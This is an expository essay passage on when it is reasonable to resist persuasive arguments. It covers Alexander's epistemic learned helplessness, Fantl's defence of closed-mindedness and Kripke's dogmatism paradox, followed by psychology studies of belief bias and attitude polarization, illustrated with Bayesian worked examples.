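Tom could resist Ruth's argument more modestly than Clare, whose talk of a forger would protect her belief from anything the cameras showed. Suppose Ruth improves her argument until Tom can't fault any step, and he admits this but says he still doesn't believe the conclusion. He doubts his own ability to judge arguments, whereas in a Moorean shift he would rely on his confidence that the landlord stayed away. Anyone who has fallen for a clever argument before has some reason to distrust the feeling of being convinced, though Ruth will probably call Tom stubborn.

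### When false claims sound as good as true ones

Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, whose *Ages in Chaos* rewrites ancient history. The book seemed obviously correct to him, then the rebuttals did, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds. Reading other cranks ended this cycle. They explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilization, or giant waves from a meteor strike. Each theory seemed practically proven, but at most one of the four could be true, so a reader who finds them equally convincing can't consistently give any of them a credence above 0.25.

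Alexander decided that he was gullible about ancient history and would believe archaeology professors. If someone offers him a good argument against their views, he agrees that it makes sense but keeps his opinion. He calls this epistemic learned helplessness, after the psychologists' term for giving up because nothing you do seems to help.

He defends it with Bayes' rule. If arguments for false claims sound as convincing as arguments for true ones, then finding an argument convincing has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the listener should keep their prior. This doesn't justify his refusal to admit even the slightest possibility that the arguer is right, because a listener who keeps a prior of 0.05 still gives the arguer a one in twenty chance.

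A ratio of exactly 1 is also an extreme case. Suppose that in some field 80 percent of true claims and 60 percent of false ones have a convincing defence. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33, so hearing such a defence raises a credence of 0.05 only to about 0.066. This will look like no change to the arguer, but it is the correct response. A specialist might recognise the flaws in most of the bad arguments, so that only 8 percent of false claims have a defence that convinces the specialist. The ratio for that listener is 0.8 / 0.08, or 10, and the same argument raises a credence of 0.05 to 0.34.

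Some of Alexander's readers thought he had given up too early. One of them, celandine13, had found strange claims fairly easy to check. A claim that depends on five hypotheses is less likely than one that depends on a single hypothesis, a study of 15 people is weaker than a study of 15,000, and some popular books contain arithmetic mistakes that any careful reader can catch. Another reader answered that they knew people with science doctorates who sounded just as confident and thought global warming was a hoax. Chris Hallquist said that after enough replies and counter-replies it usually becomes clear who is right, as it did for him with evolution and creationism. Alexander thought that debate was unusual, because biologists have answered creationists point by point, while historians rarely answer pseudohistorians.

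These accounts may all be describing the same thing. The likelihood ratio of a convincing argument depends on how well the listener can tell good arguments from bad ones in that field. The listener can improve this ratio with work, provided that someone competent has written the replies. Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but makes an exception for carefully constructed arguments, of a kind known to be deceptive, in fields he knows little about. Ruth's argument is about a lock and three sets of keys, so Tom can't use this defence.

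### Fantl's defence of closed-mindedness

Alexander says a listener can reasonably remain unconvinced. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), the philosopher Jeremy Fantl makes the stronger claim that a listener can know an argument is misleading without being able to say what is wrong with it.

Fantl calls an argument "apparently flawless" for a person who has spent time on it, finds each step compelling and can't identify a flaw. A person is closed-minded toward an argument if they would be unwilling to lower their confidence in their own view even if they found the argument apparently flawless. Fantl doesn't mean this as an insult. Nearly everyone is rightly closed-minded toward trick proofs that 1 = 0 and Zeno's arguments that nothing moves.

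Fantl thinks the same can hold for controversial matters, such as whether vaccines cause autism or whether the Holocaust happened. His argument has two premises:

1. If a layperson knows that a controversial claim is true, there could still easily be an argument against it that they would find flawless.
2. If there could easily be such an argument, then sometimes the discovery that there is one doesn't destroy the person's knowledge.

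So laypeople can sometimes know such a claim is true even when they can't answer an argument against it. Fantl calls the first premise the Principle of Modesty. Clever people on the other side have been looking for arguments, often with methods a layperson can't assess, and it takes modesty to admit that they could fool you. Fantl quotes Thomas Kelly, who thinks a failure to find a flaw needs an explanation. If the best explanation is the listener's own limitations, the listener should remain unconvinced.

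Fantl uses a scene from *The Lord of the Rings* for the other premise. Sam Gamgee looks into a magic mirror, sees his home being wrecked and wants to turn back. Galadriel points out that when he decided to go on, he already knew such things might be happening.

Probability theory supports her, because a person's present credence has to equal the weighted average of the credences they may end up with. Let c be their credence in their own view and q the chance they give to meeting an argument they can't answer. Even if not meeting one would make them certain, meeting one can't reasonably lower their credence below this:

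lowest credence = (c − (1 − q)) / q

For someone who starts with a credence of 0.95, the limits are:

| Chance they gave to meeting an unanswerable argument | Lowest credence after meeting one |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 |

But this protects only people who actually expected the argument. An opponent who listens to Ruth and then decides that he had expected her argument is choosing his prior after seeing the evidence, as Clare did with the forger. A person may also expect some clever argument and still find the particular one surprising. Fantl allows for this and accepts that someone who only just knows a claim may lose that knowledge.

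The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind* agrees that people can sometimes still know something when they can't find the flaw in an argument against it, but disagrees about why. The logician Graham Priest has argued that some contradictions are true. The reviewer can't find the flaw in his argument and still believes that no contradictions are true, but only because most expert logicians are unpersuaded too. The reviewer thinks that someone who had no idea what logicians thought would lose this knowledge. They also think that an amateur who can't judge the arguments against a claim in climate science probably can't judge the arguments for it either.

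Fantl replies that people often understand the evidence for their own view better than the evidence against it. The reviewer doubts that this helps, since the evidence a person understands may not be representative. Fantl discusses an example from the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne that illustrates this doubt. In it, you formed careful views about government spending fifteen years ago. Today you search for recent work and find thousands of results you haven't read, some of which evidently challenge your view. Ballantyne thinks that beliefs on such matters rarely stay rational after a discovery like this. Fantl is more optimistic but offers no way to measure how often they do.

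The reviewer also imagines a novice and an expert who both know something and then meet a counterargument in which neither can find a flaw. The counterargument surprises the expert more, so the expert may lose knowledge while the novice, looking on, keeps it, which seems absurd. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, says that a novice who learns of the expert's failure gains further evidence and may lose knowledge too. This deals with the example but concedes a good deal to the reviewer, because the novice's knowledge now depends partly on how the experts respond to the argument.

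### The dogmatism paradox

If people can know that an argument against them is misleading, it may seem that they needn't listen to it. The philosopher Saul Kripke turned this thought into a paradox in a lecture in 1972. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) quotes his steps. In plain words, for a person A and a claim p, they are:

1. If A knows p, knows that p entails q, and infers q on that basis, then A knows q.
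2. If p is true, any evidence against p is misleading, meaning that it leads to a false conclusion.
3. A knows p, and A knows step 2.
4. Therefore A knows that any evidence against p is misleading.
5. If A knows that a certain kind of action leads to a certain result, and A wants above all to avoid that result, then A should resolve now not to act in that way.
6. Therefore A should resolve not to be influenced by any evidence against p.

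Step 6 follows from step 5 if the action is doubting p because of later evidence and the result is losing a true belief or gaining a false one. Each premise looks harmless, but together they imply that anyone who knows something is true may stop listening to people who disagree.

Gilbert Harman argued in 1973 that new evidence can change what a person knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates this with a parked car. The owner knows that the car is in the car park, and infers that if Doug, a reliable colleague, reported seeing a car just like it towed away, the report would be misleading. When Doug does report this, the owner no longer knows that the car is there, and so no longer knows that the report is misleading.

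Suppose the owner is 99 percent sure that the car is still there. Doug has a 90 percent chance of reporting a towing if the car is gone and a 1 percent chance if it isn't, since he might mistake a similar car for the owner's. Before Doug speaks, the claim "either Doug won't report a towing or my car is still there" has a probability of 99.1 percent. After he reports a towing, the probability that the car is still there is 52 percent. The owner was right to be nearly certain of the earlier claim, but mainly because Doug was unlikely to report a towing.

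Kripke was not satisfied with Harman's answer, because his own argument was about a resolution made in advance. While the owner still knows where the car is, they could stop taking Doug's calls. Harman's answer also doesn't cover evidence too weak to destroy knowledge. Someone who knows that a coin is fair may still know it after a short run of heads, but giving the run no weight would be dogmatic.

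A better answer may be to base the decision on probabilities instead of knowledge. Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and dogmatism*, describes the best existing responses as fallibilist in this sense. The owner who is 99 percent sure still has a 1 percent chance of having lost the car, and hearing Doug out takes almost no effort. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that looking at free evidence before a decision never lowers its expected value. But evidence is not always free. Nobody has time to read every argument that the Earth is flat, and a person can skip most of them without resolving to ignore whatever they contain.

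Fantl accepts Kripke's conclusion in some cases. He says that if you know an argument is misleading, you should disregard it. An obvious objection is that people may only think they know. *“Dogmatism” and Dogmatism* (Biro, 2022) treats this objection as central, because people's attitude to evidence depends on what they think they know. Fantl answers the objection by saying that people can misapply a true principle. "If the gun is empty, it's safe to shoot" is true even though someone may wrongly believe that a gun is empty. But that person can check the gun. One of the main ways to check whether you know something is to see how your belief stands up to the case against it, and the closed-minded person has decided in advance not to count the result.

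The reviewer calls the resulting policy "ostrich epistemology." Fantl agrees that a viewer who hears many historians testify on television that Washington was not the first American president would no longer know that he was. Fantl's principle therefore implies that a viewer who learns the historians are about to speak should change the channel.

### Judging a claim by its advocates

A listener can also learn from who is making the argument. In a 2019 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan suggests asking whether an argument is stronger or weaker than you would have expected. One of the cleverest people he knows keeps sending him links in support of social justice, and they have lowered his opinion of the movement. He reasons that if even this friend can't defend it well, it probably has no good defence.

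If, as in the earlier figures, an able advocate can find a convincing defence for 80 percent of true claims and 60 percent of false ones, then failing to find one has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5. Failure halves the odds that the claim is true, lowering a credence of 0.05 to 0.026, while success raises the odds by only a third. But if the actual percentages were equal, as Alexander supposes, neither good nor bad arguments would be evidence about the claim. So a listener who dismisses good arguments for a claim because anyone can argue for anything can't count bad arguments for it as evidence against it.

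Caplan's readers found several problems. Peter Gerdes pointed out that people on social media rarely make their best case. They mostly post whatever shows loyalty to their side, so weak arguments circulate even when strong ones exist. Another reader, Mark Z, thought that foolish people choose sides more or less at random, and warned that Caplan's rule would tempt people to argue only with their silliest opponents. A third noticed that the same link would count in favour of the claim if a fool had sent it. This makes some sense, because a fool's link suggests that cleverer supporters have something better. Caplan's inference is safest when the advocate is capable, has tried hard and wants to persuade this listener.

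In *The failure of counter-arguments argument*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a reader's failure to find a flaw in an argument is much weaker evidence for it than the failure of many well-informed critics. For the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous, he estimates that about 30 percent of its strength comes from the argument itself and 70 percent from the failure of its critics.

Readers replied that if an argument becomes more credible when experts can't refute it, it must become less credible when it fails to convince them. Armstrong agreed, though he thought this was a small worry for AI because he doubted that the experts were judging the argument rationally. The more serious difficulty is that somebody has to decide whether the criticisms failed, and creationists find the criticisms of creationism unconvincing too. Armstrong admitted that this was a judgement call. Someone who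 already believes the argument is badly placed to make that call, so the method works best for a bystander who can compare both sides.

### Choosing whom to listen to

Most people settle far more questions by deciding whom to trust than by weighing arguments. Dutilh Novaes divides the exchange of arguments into three stages:

- **Attention:** the listener has to come across the arguer at all, among everyone else competing for notice.
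- **Choice:** the listener decides which of these people are worth engaging with, judging both their competence and their goodwill.
- **Engagement:** the listener considers what the argument says, and may then change their mind.

An argument can fail at any of these stages, and its quality matters mainly at the last one.

Dutilh Novaes illustrates this with two people who gave up extreme views. Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, which her grandfather founded and whose members picket the funerals of gay men and soldiers. She met more tolerant opinions at her state schools, but they had little effect on her. In 2009 she joined Twitter to spread the church's message and got into long arguments with critics, including David Abitbol, a web designer in Jerusalem. She already doubted that the Bible supported some of the church's predictions about the end of the world. Over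 time she came to care what her critics thought of her, and they helped her find inconsistencies in the church's teaching. She left in November 2012.

Derek Black, whose father founded the white supremacist website Stormfront, was homeschooled and met few outsiders before going to college in Florida at 21. When a fellow student revealed who Black was, most of the others broke off contact, but a small group of Jewish students invited Black to their Friday dinners. Some of them argued with Black there. Black would cite a dozen studies on race and intelligence, and they would respond with 150 newer and better ones and explain the statistics. Each time, Black gave up only the point that had failed, later explaining that "everything else is still there." After a year or two, Black had given up every point, and publicly renounced white supremacy in 2013.

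Phelps-Roper and Black both had a lot to lose, and both changed their minds only after they had come to respect the people arguing with them. But these are two selected cases, based on what each of them said afterwards. Dutilh Novaes regards respect as necessary but not sufficient. She also warns that people often can't tell what changed their minds, and that a wish to belong may cause a change they credit to arguments. Phelps-Roper and Black each later formed a lasting relationship with one of their critics, and nobody knows how many people in their position made similar friends but kept their beliefs.

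Relying this heavily on trust can still be rational. A listener who suspects an arguer of leaving out contrary evidence should expect a convincing case whether or not the claim is true, so hearing one is weaker evidence for the claim (the likelihood ratio is closer to 1). Dutilh Novaes considers it not entirely unreasonable for people who refuse vaccines to suspect drug companies of serving their own interests, but she points out that the same process spreads conspiracy theories. Trust helps people only if they trust reliable sources, and two groups that trust different sources can come to disagree more even if neither reasons badly.

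### Caution, dogmatism and their costs

A cautious person and a dogmatist may give Ruth the same answer. One difference is that the cautious person also doubts arguments for conclusions they like. Alexander uses this as a check for isolated demands for rigor. He passes it on ancient history, because he distrusts his judgement of any argument on the subject and has no favourite theory.

People who are reasonable to remain unconvinced could also still be persuaded by something else. Alexander gives the example of doctors who ignore exciting new studies. They know that many such studies turn out to be wrong, so they wait until other researchers have repeated the work and someone has analysed all the results together. They require stronger evidence than a single study, but they could say in advance what evidence would be enough.

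Even honest caution has a serious drawback, because it preserves whatever beliefs a person started with. Alexander remarks that someone who grows up in the right circles will find it weird to hear that astrology doesn't work. Rejecting weird claims protects that person's belief in astrology as well as it protects another person's belief in medicine. If Phelps-Roper had always rejected such claims, she would probably still be in the church. Deferring to experts is better, but the listener has to recognize the experts first, and Phelps-Roper grew up thinking she already knew whom to obey.

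This caution also has a downside for everyone else, so Alexander is glad that some people never learn it. He thinks they are more likely to become homeopaths or terrorists, but also that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. *Good Calories, Bad Calories*, a book that attacks mainstream advice on diet, frightened him because he could not tell whether its argument was as unsound as Velikovsky's. One reader said they would accept more homeopaths and terrorists in exchange for a more rational public. Alexander expected many new terrorists and homeopaths for each person who improved, though neither he nor the reader had any figures.

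Fantl's closed-minded listener may also lose the chance to persuade the other person honestly. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, argues that when harmful false beliefs are spreading, we have good reason to engage with at least some of the people who hold them. Fantl agrees that this can work, but he finds it hard to do honestly. He imagines a friend who believes a secret cult has taken over the government and wants a point-by-point discussion. Pretending that the friend might persuade you is deceptive, but if you admit that nothing they say will change your mind, they will probably stop listening, and Fantl doesn't think this is irrational of them. Similarly, if Tom tells Ruth that no argument of hers will ever change his mind, she has less reason to listen to his arguments.

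## How people judge arguments for conclusions they dislike

Psychologists have tested whether people distrust arguments for welcome conclusions as much as arguments for unwelcome ones, as a cautious listener would. They usually give both sides of a dispute the same arguments and compare their judgements. In most of these experiments, people judge an argument more harshly when they dislike its conclusion. It is much less clear whether this means that they reason badly, or whether it drives the two sides further apart.

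### Judging whether a conclusion follows

Tom accepted that Ruth's conclusion follows from her premises, but not every opponent would. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students at Plymouth Polytechnic a set of syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The students had to assume that the premises were true and say whether the conclusion necessarily followed. Some of the syllogisms were valid and others were not, and some conclusions were believable and others were not. For example, these two have the same believable conclusion:

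- No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.
- No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The first is valid. The second is not, because its premises could be true even if the only addictive things in the world were expensive cigarettes. The percentages of students who accepted each kind of conclusion were:

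| | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid, believable | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 |

People accept believable conclusions more often than unbelievable ones, whether or not the conclusions follow from the premises. Psychologists call this belief bias. Logic also had an effect, since the students accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones overall. But when a valid argument had an unbelievable conclusion, only about half of them recognized that it was valid.

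This mistake differs from a Moorean shift, because these students had to take the premises as given. They could reject the conclusion only by saying, wrongly, that it did not follow.

The researchers checked several other explanations. The first experiment put the premises inside a newspaper-style passage of about 80 words, but the bias was just as strong in the second, where students saw only the premises. The bias also remained in the third, where the instructions stressed that students should answer yes if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically. Students who accepted one valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion were hardly more likely than the others to accept a second one, so they did not divide into logical people and biased people.

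Belief made more difference when the argument was invalid. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. One is that people check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. The other is that they misunderstand logical necessity. A conclusion can be compatible with the premises without following from them, and some people may think compatibility is enough.

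If the first explanation is right, a hostile audience is better than a friendly one at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. When the conclusions were unbelievable, the students accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones by 38, 49 and 47 percentage points in the three experiments. When the conclusions were believable, the differences were 0, 20 and 24 points.

Anup Gampa and colleagues (2019) found belief bias in politics as well. They asked liberals and conservatives to judge syllogisms whose conclusions favoured one side or the other. Both groups often rejected valid arguments for the other side and accepted invalid ones for their own. Each group was therefore better than the other at finding flaws in arguments for the opposing side.

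### Two standards for evidence

Most everyday arguments only make their conclusions probable, so the listener also has to decide how much evidence is enough. According to Gilovich, people ask "Can I believe this?" about a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one. The answer to the first question is usually yes, because almost any claim has some evidence in its favour, and the answer to the second is usually no, because almost any evidence has another possible explanation. A person can therefore keep a belief for years by asking the convenient question each time, without knowingly accepting a bad argument. The same habit can lead to isolated demands for rigor, where a person applies strict standards only to claims they dislike.

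Psychologists call it motivated skepticism when people examine unwelcome conclusions more strictly than welcome ones. Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested for it in 1992 with a fake medical test, described in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996). Participants tested their own saliva for an enzyme deficiency that does not exist. The researchers told them the reaction could take from ten seconds to two minutes. Participants who believed they had the deficiency waited about 30 seconds longer than the others before deciding the test was finished. They also rated the test as less accurate and were more likely to suggest other explanations for the result.

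Edwards and Smith looked for the same habit in how people judge arguments. They gave students at the University of Michigan two short arguments on each of seven issues, one for each side. One argument was that the death penalty should stay because an executed person can never commit another crime. The researchers asked the students to rate how well each conclusion followed from its premise, and stressed that this was a different question from whether the conclusion was true. On five of the seven issues, students rated arguments against their own view about half as strong as arguments for it. They also took longer to read the unwelcome arguments. The researchers later asked for any thoughts about the conclusions. Students usually listed more thoughts when they disagreed, and most of these were objections.

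The other two issues were random alcohol checks for drivers and death sentences for murderers under 16, and neither showed a clear difference. In a second experiment, people who felt strongly about an issue listed more objections than people who held equally extreme views with less emotion, though some of the extra objections repeated the same point in different words.

In these experiments, the welcome and unwelcome arguments were different, so they may not have been equally good. Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by using each participant's own arguments. Participants solved simple reasoning problems and wrote down a reason for each answer. They then judged answers and reasons that supposedly came from other people who had disagreed with them. One of these answers, along with its reason, was actually the participant's own, and the researchers pretended that the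 participant had originally answered differently. Among participants who did not notice, more than half rejected their own argument (56 percent in one experiment and 58 percent in the other).

The extra strictness was also useful, because participants were more likely to reject their own argument when their original answer had been wrong. They had been too easy on themselves when they wrote it, and judging it as a stranger's work helped them see the mistake. Tom may therefore be a better judge of Ruth's argument about the keys than a friend who already suspects the landlord.

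### The death penalty experiment

The best-known experiment on this subject appears in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). Guess and Coppock, who later repeated it, describe its procedure and results in detail in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020).

The researchers selected 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty from 151 Stanford undergraduates who had answered questions about it in class. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. The studies used different methods. One method was to compare murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other was to compare neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so that neither result always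 came from the better method.

For each study, the students first read only the result and said how much it had changed their views. They then read about the method and what critics had said about it, rated the study, and said again how much their views had changed. All the scales ran from −8 to 8. The average answers were:

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
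| How well done: study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.7 |

In the first four rows, both groups rated the study on their own side as better, which Lord and colleagues called biased assimilation. The last row appears to show attitude polarization, meaning that the two sides moved further apart after seeing the same evidence. Biased assimilation does not imply polarization, because a person can think that a study is poor and still become slightly less confident because of it.

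At first, the students reported moving with the evidence. After reading only the results, supporters of the death penalty said that the study that found deterrence had moved them 1.3 points towards it and that the other study had moved them 0.7 points away. Opponents reported moving 0.4 points towards it and 0.9 points away. But after reading about the methods and the criticisms, supporters said that even the study against deterrence had made them 0.7 points more favourable, and opponents said that the study that found deterrence had made them 0.9 points less favourable. The details may have given them reasons to dismiss the result they disliked.

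The last row shows only how the students said their views had changed. The researchers did not compare the students' views before and after the experiment. They also had no comparison group that read something else, so they could not tell what effect reading the two studies had.

### Strong feelings and political knowledge

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found the evidence for polarization unconvincing for the first of these reasons. They noted that many researchers had measured attitudes directly, before and after presenting arguments, and found no polarization. But they suspected that the arguments in those experiments were too dull to make anyone defensive. They also thought a single question was a poor measure, because people who start at the end of a scale can't become more extreme on it. So they used arguments from real campaign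 groups and political parties, and measured attitudes with six questions.

Researchers at Stony Brook University ran two experiments on gun control and affirmative action, with 126 and 136 students. In one task, the students saw a grid of sixteen hidden arguments, labelled only with their sources, such as the National Rifle Association, and could open eight. The researchers asked them to be even-handed so that they could explain the issue to other students, but the most politically knowledgeable third of the students chose 70 to 75 percent of their arguments from groups on their own side.

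In the other task, the students rated four arguments for each side. Those with strong views or a good knowledge of politics gave higher ratings to arguments they agreed with and spent 25 to 50 percent longer on those they disagreed with. In the second experiment, they also listed their thoughts, and most of their thoughts about the arguments they disagreed with were attacks. Students with weak views or little knowledge showed little or no bias in most of the comparisons. Being well informed did not make students fairer to opposing arguments, since informed students could more easily think of objections.

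Taber and Lodge found that students' views became more extreme after they rated the arguments, mainly among students who were knowledgeable, held strong views or processed the arguments with the most bias. Views were measured on a scale from 0 (completely against) to 1 (completely in favour). They estimated that a student in the most knowledgeable third who began at 0.8 on affirmative action would end at about 0.87, while one who began at 0.2 would end at about 0.11. The students whose ratings were the most even-handed did not polarize.

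This is better evidence than reported change, and it connects biased ratings with polarization. But each of these subgroups had only about 40 students, and again nobody answered the attitude questions twice without reading the arguments. Thinking about an issue for half an hour might alone make people's views more extreme.

### Which findings survived

Later experiments have confirmed that people rate evidence more favorably when it supports their view. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found a substantial bias on two controversial issues. Guess and Coppock repeated the death penalty experiment online in 2014 with 118 people. Supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the study that supported their view 3.2 points higher than that of the study that opposed it, and among opponents the difference was 2.8 points. In the original 1979 experiment, the differences were 3.1 and 1.8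 points.

The evidence for polarization is much weaker. According to Guess and Coppock, people often report moving apart, but no repeat of the death penalty experiment that measured views before and after has found that they do. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization happens after people read mixed evidence, but not often. They distinguished it from a shift from a neutral to a moderate position, which they regarded as forming an opinion for the first time.

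Guess and Coppock also added the comparison that the original experiment lacked. Participants (686, according to a later list of corrections, *Errata*) each read two studies about the death penalty. The researchers randomly assigned whether each study found that the death penalty deters crime, found the opposite or was inconclusive, which let them isolate the effect of the evidence.

On average, both supporters and opponents of the death penalty shifted their views toward the evidence they read. In both groups, people who read two studies supporting deterrence believed in it more strongly than people who read two studies against it, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Support for the death penalty itself changed less, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents, and the opponents' change was too small to distinguish from chance.

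The best test of polarization is to compare people who read one study on each side with people who read two inconclusive ones. Both supporters and opponents in the first group believed in deterrence more strongly than their counterparts in the second, by about 0.3 points, though for supporters the difference could have been chance. If mixed evidence drove people apart, supporters in the first group should have believed in it more strongly and opponents less strongly.

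But the people who read mixed evidence reported even larger shifts in opposite directions than the Stanford students had. People asked how a study changed their view may partly be reporting what their view is.

Guess and Coppock ran two more experiments of this kind. One was on gun control, with a national sample of 2,122 people, shortly after the mass shooting in Orlando in 2016. The other used videos about the minimum wage. Across all three experiments, 23 of their 24 main estimates pointed in the direction of the evidence, although many were small. They also found no general tendency for strong partisans or people with extreme views to move the wrong way. (The claim that evidence against a view can strengthen it, known as the backfire effect, is closely related.)

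These results are averages, and the researchers admit that some individuals may have moved the other way. In the minimum-wage experiment, opinions varied more among people who watched one particular pair of opposing videos than among people who watched videos that took no side. Either some people in the first group had moved in opposite directions, or some had responded much more strongly than others. Taber and Lodge may also be right that campaign arguments provoke people more than research findings do. Polarization probably happens, but it is not the usual effect of showing people mixed evidence.

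### Unequal ratings without a double standard

Biased ratings look irrational because both sides are judging the same study. But suppose that someone publishes a study that contradicts a certain view. Before anyone knows the result, everyone agrees that the study has a 70 percent chance of being reliable, in which case its result is correct. Otherwise its result is random and has an even chance of being right. If the view is true, the probability of a result against it is 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. If the view is false, the probability is 0.7 + 0.15, or 0.85. Bayes' rule then gives:

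| | Believer | Disbeliever |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in the view, before | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Credence in the view, after | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Chance that the study is reliable, before | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Chance that the study is reliable, after | 0.32 | 0.81 |

The believer now thinks the study is probably unreliable, while the disbeliever thinks it is probably reliable. Neither has used a double standard, because a study that reaches a surprising conclusion is more likely to contain a mistake, as the one on faster-than-light neutrinos did. The believer has also taken the study into account, and is much less sure of the view than before.

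Suppose a second study, with the same chance of being reliable, finds the opposite. The two results cancel out, and the believer and disbeliever return to 0.90 and 0.10. But the believer gives the unwelcome study an 8 percent chance of being reliable and the welcome one a 74 percent chance, while the disbeliever's figures are the reverse. These ratings are even more lopsided than those of the Stanford students, but neither person's view has become more extreme.

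Examining unwelcome arguments more closely can also be rational. Edwards and Smith point out that searching for a mistake takes effort, so it makes sense to search where a mistake is likely. After the first study, the believer puts the chance that it is unreliable at 68 percent, and the disbeliever puts it at 19 percent. The believer therefore has more reason to spend time checking its methods.

This defence assumes that people had good reasons for their original beliefs, and Edwards and Smith doubt that this is always true of subjects such as abortion. It also can't justify rewording one objection and counting each version as a separate objection. It applies better to judging whether a study is reliable than to judging whether a conclusion follows from a premise. Evans's students had no good reason to let the truth of a conclusion affect their answers, because they only had to say whether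 it followed.

Taber and Lodge are undecided about whether resisting opposing arguments is rational. They think people may reasonably give more weight to a carefully formed opinion than to new claims from political opponents who are trying to win. But they also say that someone who distorts all new information to fit what they already believe can't respond rationally to the world.

### How rational people could move apart

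The believer and the disbeliever both became less confident in the view because they agreed about how probable the result was if the view was true and if it was false. They therefore had the same likelihood ratio, and a ratio below 1 lowers every credence between 0 and 1. To move in opposite directions, they would also have to disagree about at least one of those probabilities.

Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in 2014 how this can happen to people who follow Bayes' rule. When Ruth and Tom had seen only the window, Ruth's credence that the landlord came in was 0.91 and Tom's was 0.34. Suppose the building's caretaker then remarks, unprompted, that the landlord was away all week. Ruth and Tom agree that an honest caretaker would have a 50 percent chance of volunteering this if the landlord had stayed away and a 5 percent chance if he had come in. They also agree that for a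 caretaker covering for the landlord, the chances would be 20 percent and 80 percent. But Ruth is 90 percent sure that the caretaker is covering for him, while Tom puts the chance at only 10 percent.

| | Before the remark | Likelihood ratio | After the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.91 | 3.2 | 0.97 |
| Tom | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The same remark makes Ruth more confident that the visit happened and Tom less confident. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, because they disagreed about the caretaker as well as about the landlord. Similarly, if supporters and opponents of the death penalty trust different researchers, mixed evidence could move their views further apart. Distrust alone doesn't have this effect. If Ruth thought the caretaker would say the same thing whatever had happened, the remark would not change her view. It makes her more confident only because she thinks the caretaker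 is more likely to say it when there is something to hide.

Thomas Kelly, in a 2008 paper on disagreement and dogmatism, describes how two sides that start with the same evidence may reasonably move further apart. Suppose that two studies disagree and each has a real flaw. Each side closely examines only the study it dislikes, finds the flaw and gives that study less weight. The two sides now know different things, and each may be responding reasonably to what it knows.

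However, people who know they have examined only one study closely should allow for that. If a careful search finds a flaw in eight studies out of ten, finding one in the unwelcome study is weak evidence about which of the two is better. The welcome study probably has a flaw too, but the people who like its conclusion have not looked for it.

Kevin Dorst's "Rational Polarization" (2023) explains why searching for something can shift people's beliefs in a predictable direction. His example is deciding whether a string of letters with gaps can be completed to make a word. Someone who finds a word knows there is one, but someone who doesn't can't be sure whether there is none or they missed it, so it is unclear how much confidence they should lose. In an experiment, Dorst asked people how likely it was that a coin had landed heads. One group saw a string that could be completed only if the coin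 had landed heads, and the other saw one only if it had landed tails. On average, the first group leaned towards heads and the second towards tails.

Finding a flaw in an unwelcome argument is clear evidence against it, but failing to find one is hard to interpret. Dorst argues that people who search for flaws can therefore expect to become more confident in their own views, even if each search is also likely to make them more accurate. This conflicts with the rule that a person's present confidence in a claim must equal the average of the levels of confidence they may end up with. He argues that the rule fails when people can't be sure what their evidence supports. This is the most controversial part of his argument, because critics can reply that people who foresee the shift should correct for it.

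All three accounts show that polarization can be rational, but not that the participants in any particular experiment were rational. To find that out, researchers would need to know whom the participants trusted, which flaws they looked for and what they found.

### Inferring a motive

If Tom judges Ruth's evidence harshly, she may conclude that he is protecting a landlord he likes. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that researchers often draw such conclusions too quickly. In a typical experiment, researchers compare how people on opposite political sides judge the same evidence, and attribute the difference to political motives. But the two sides also have different prior beliefs, and the believer and disbeliever above rated the same study very differently without any motive. Researchers don't assign people to a political side at random, so they can't easily separate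 motives from prior beliefs. Ruth has the same problem, because over ten years of phone calls Tom came to like the landlord and also gathered evidence about the landlord's habits.

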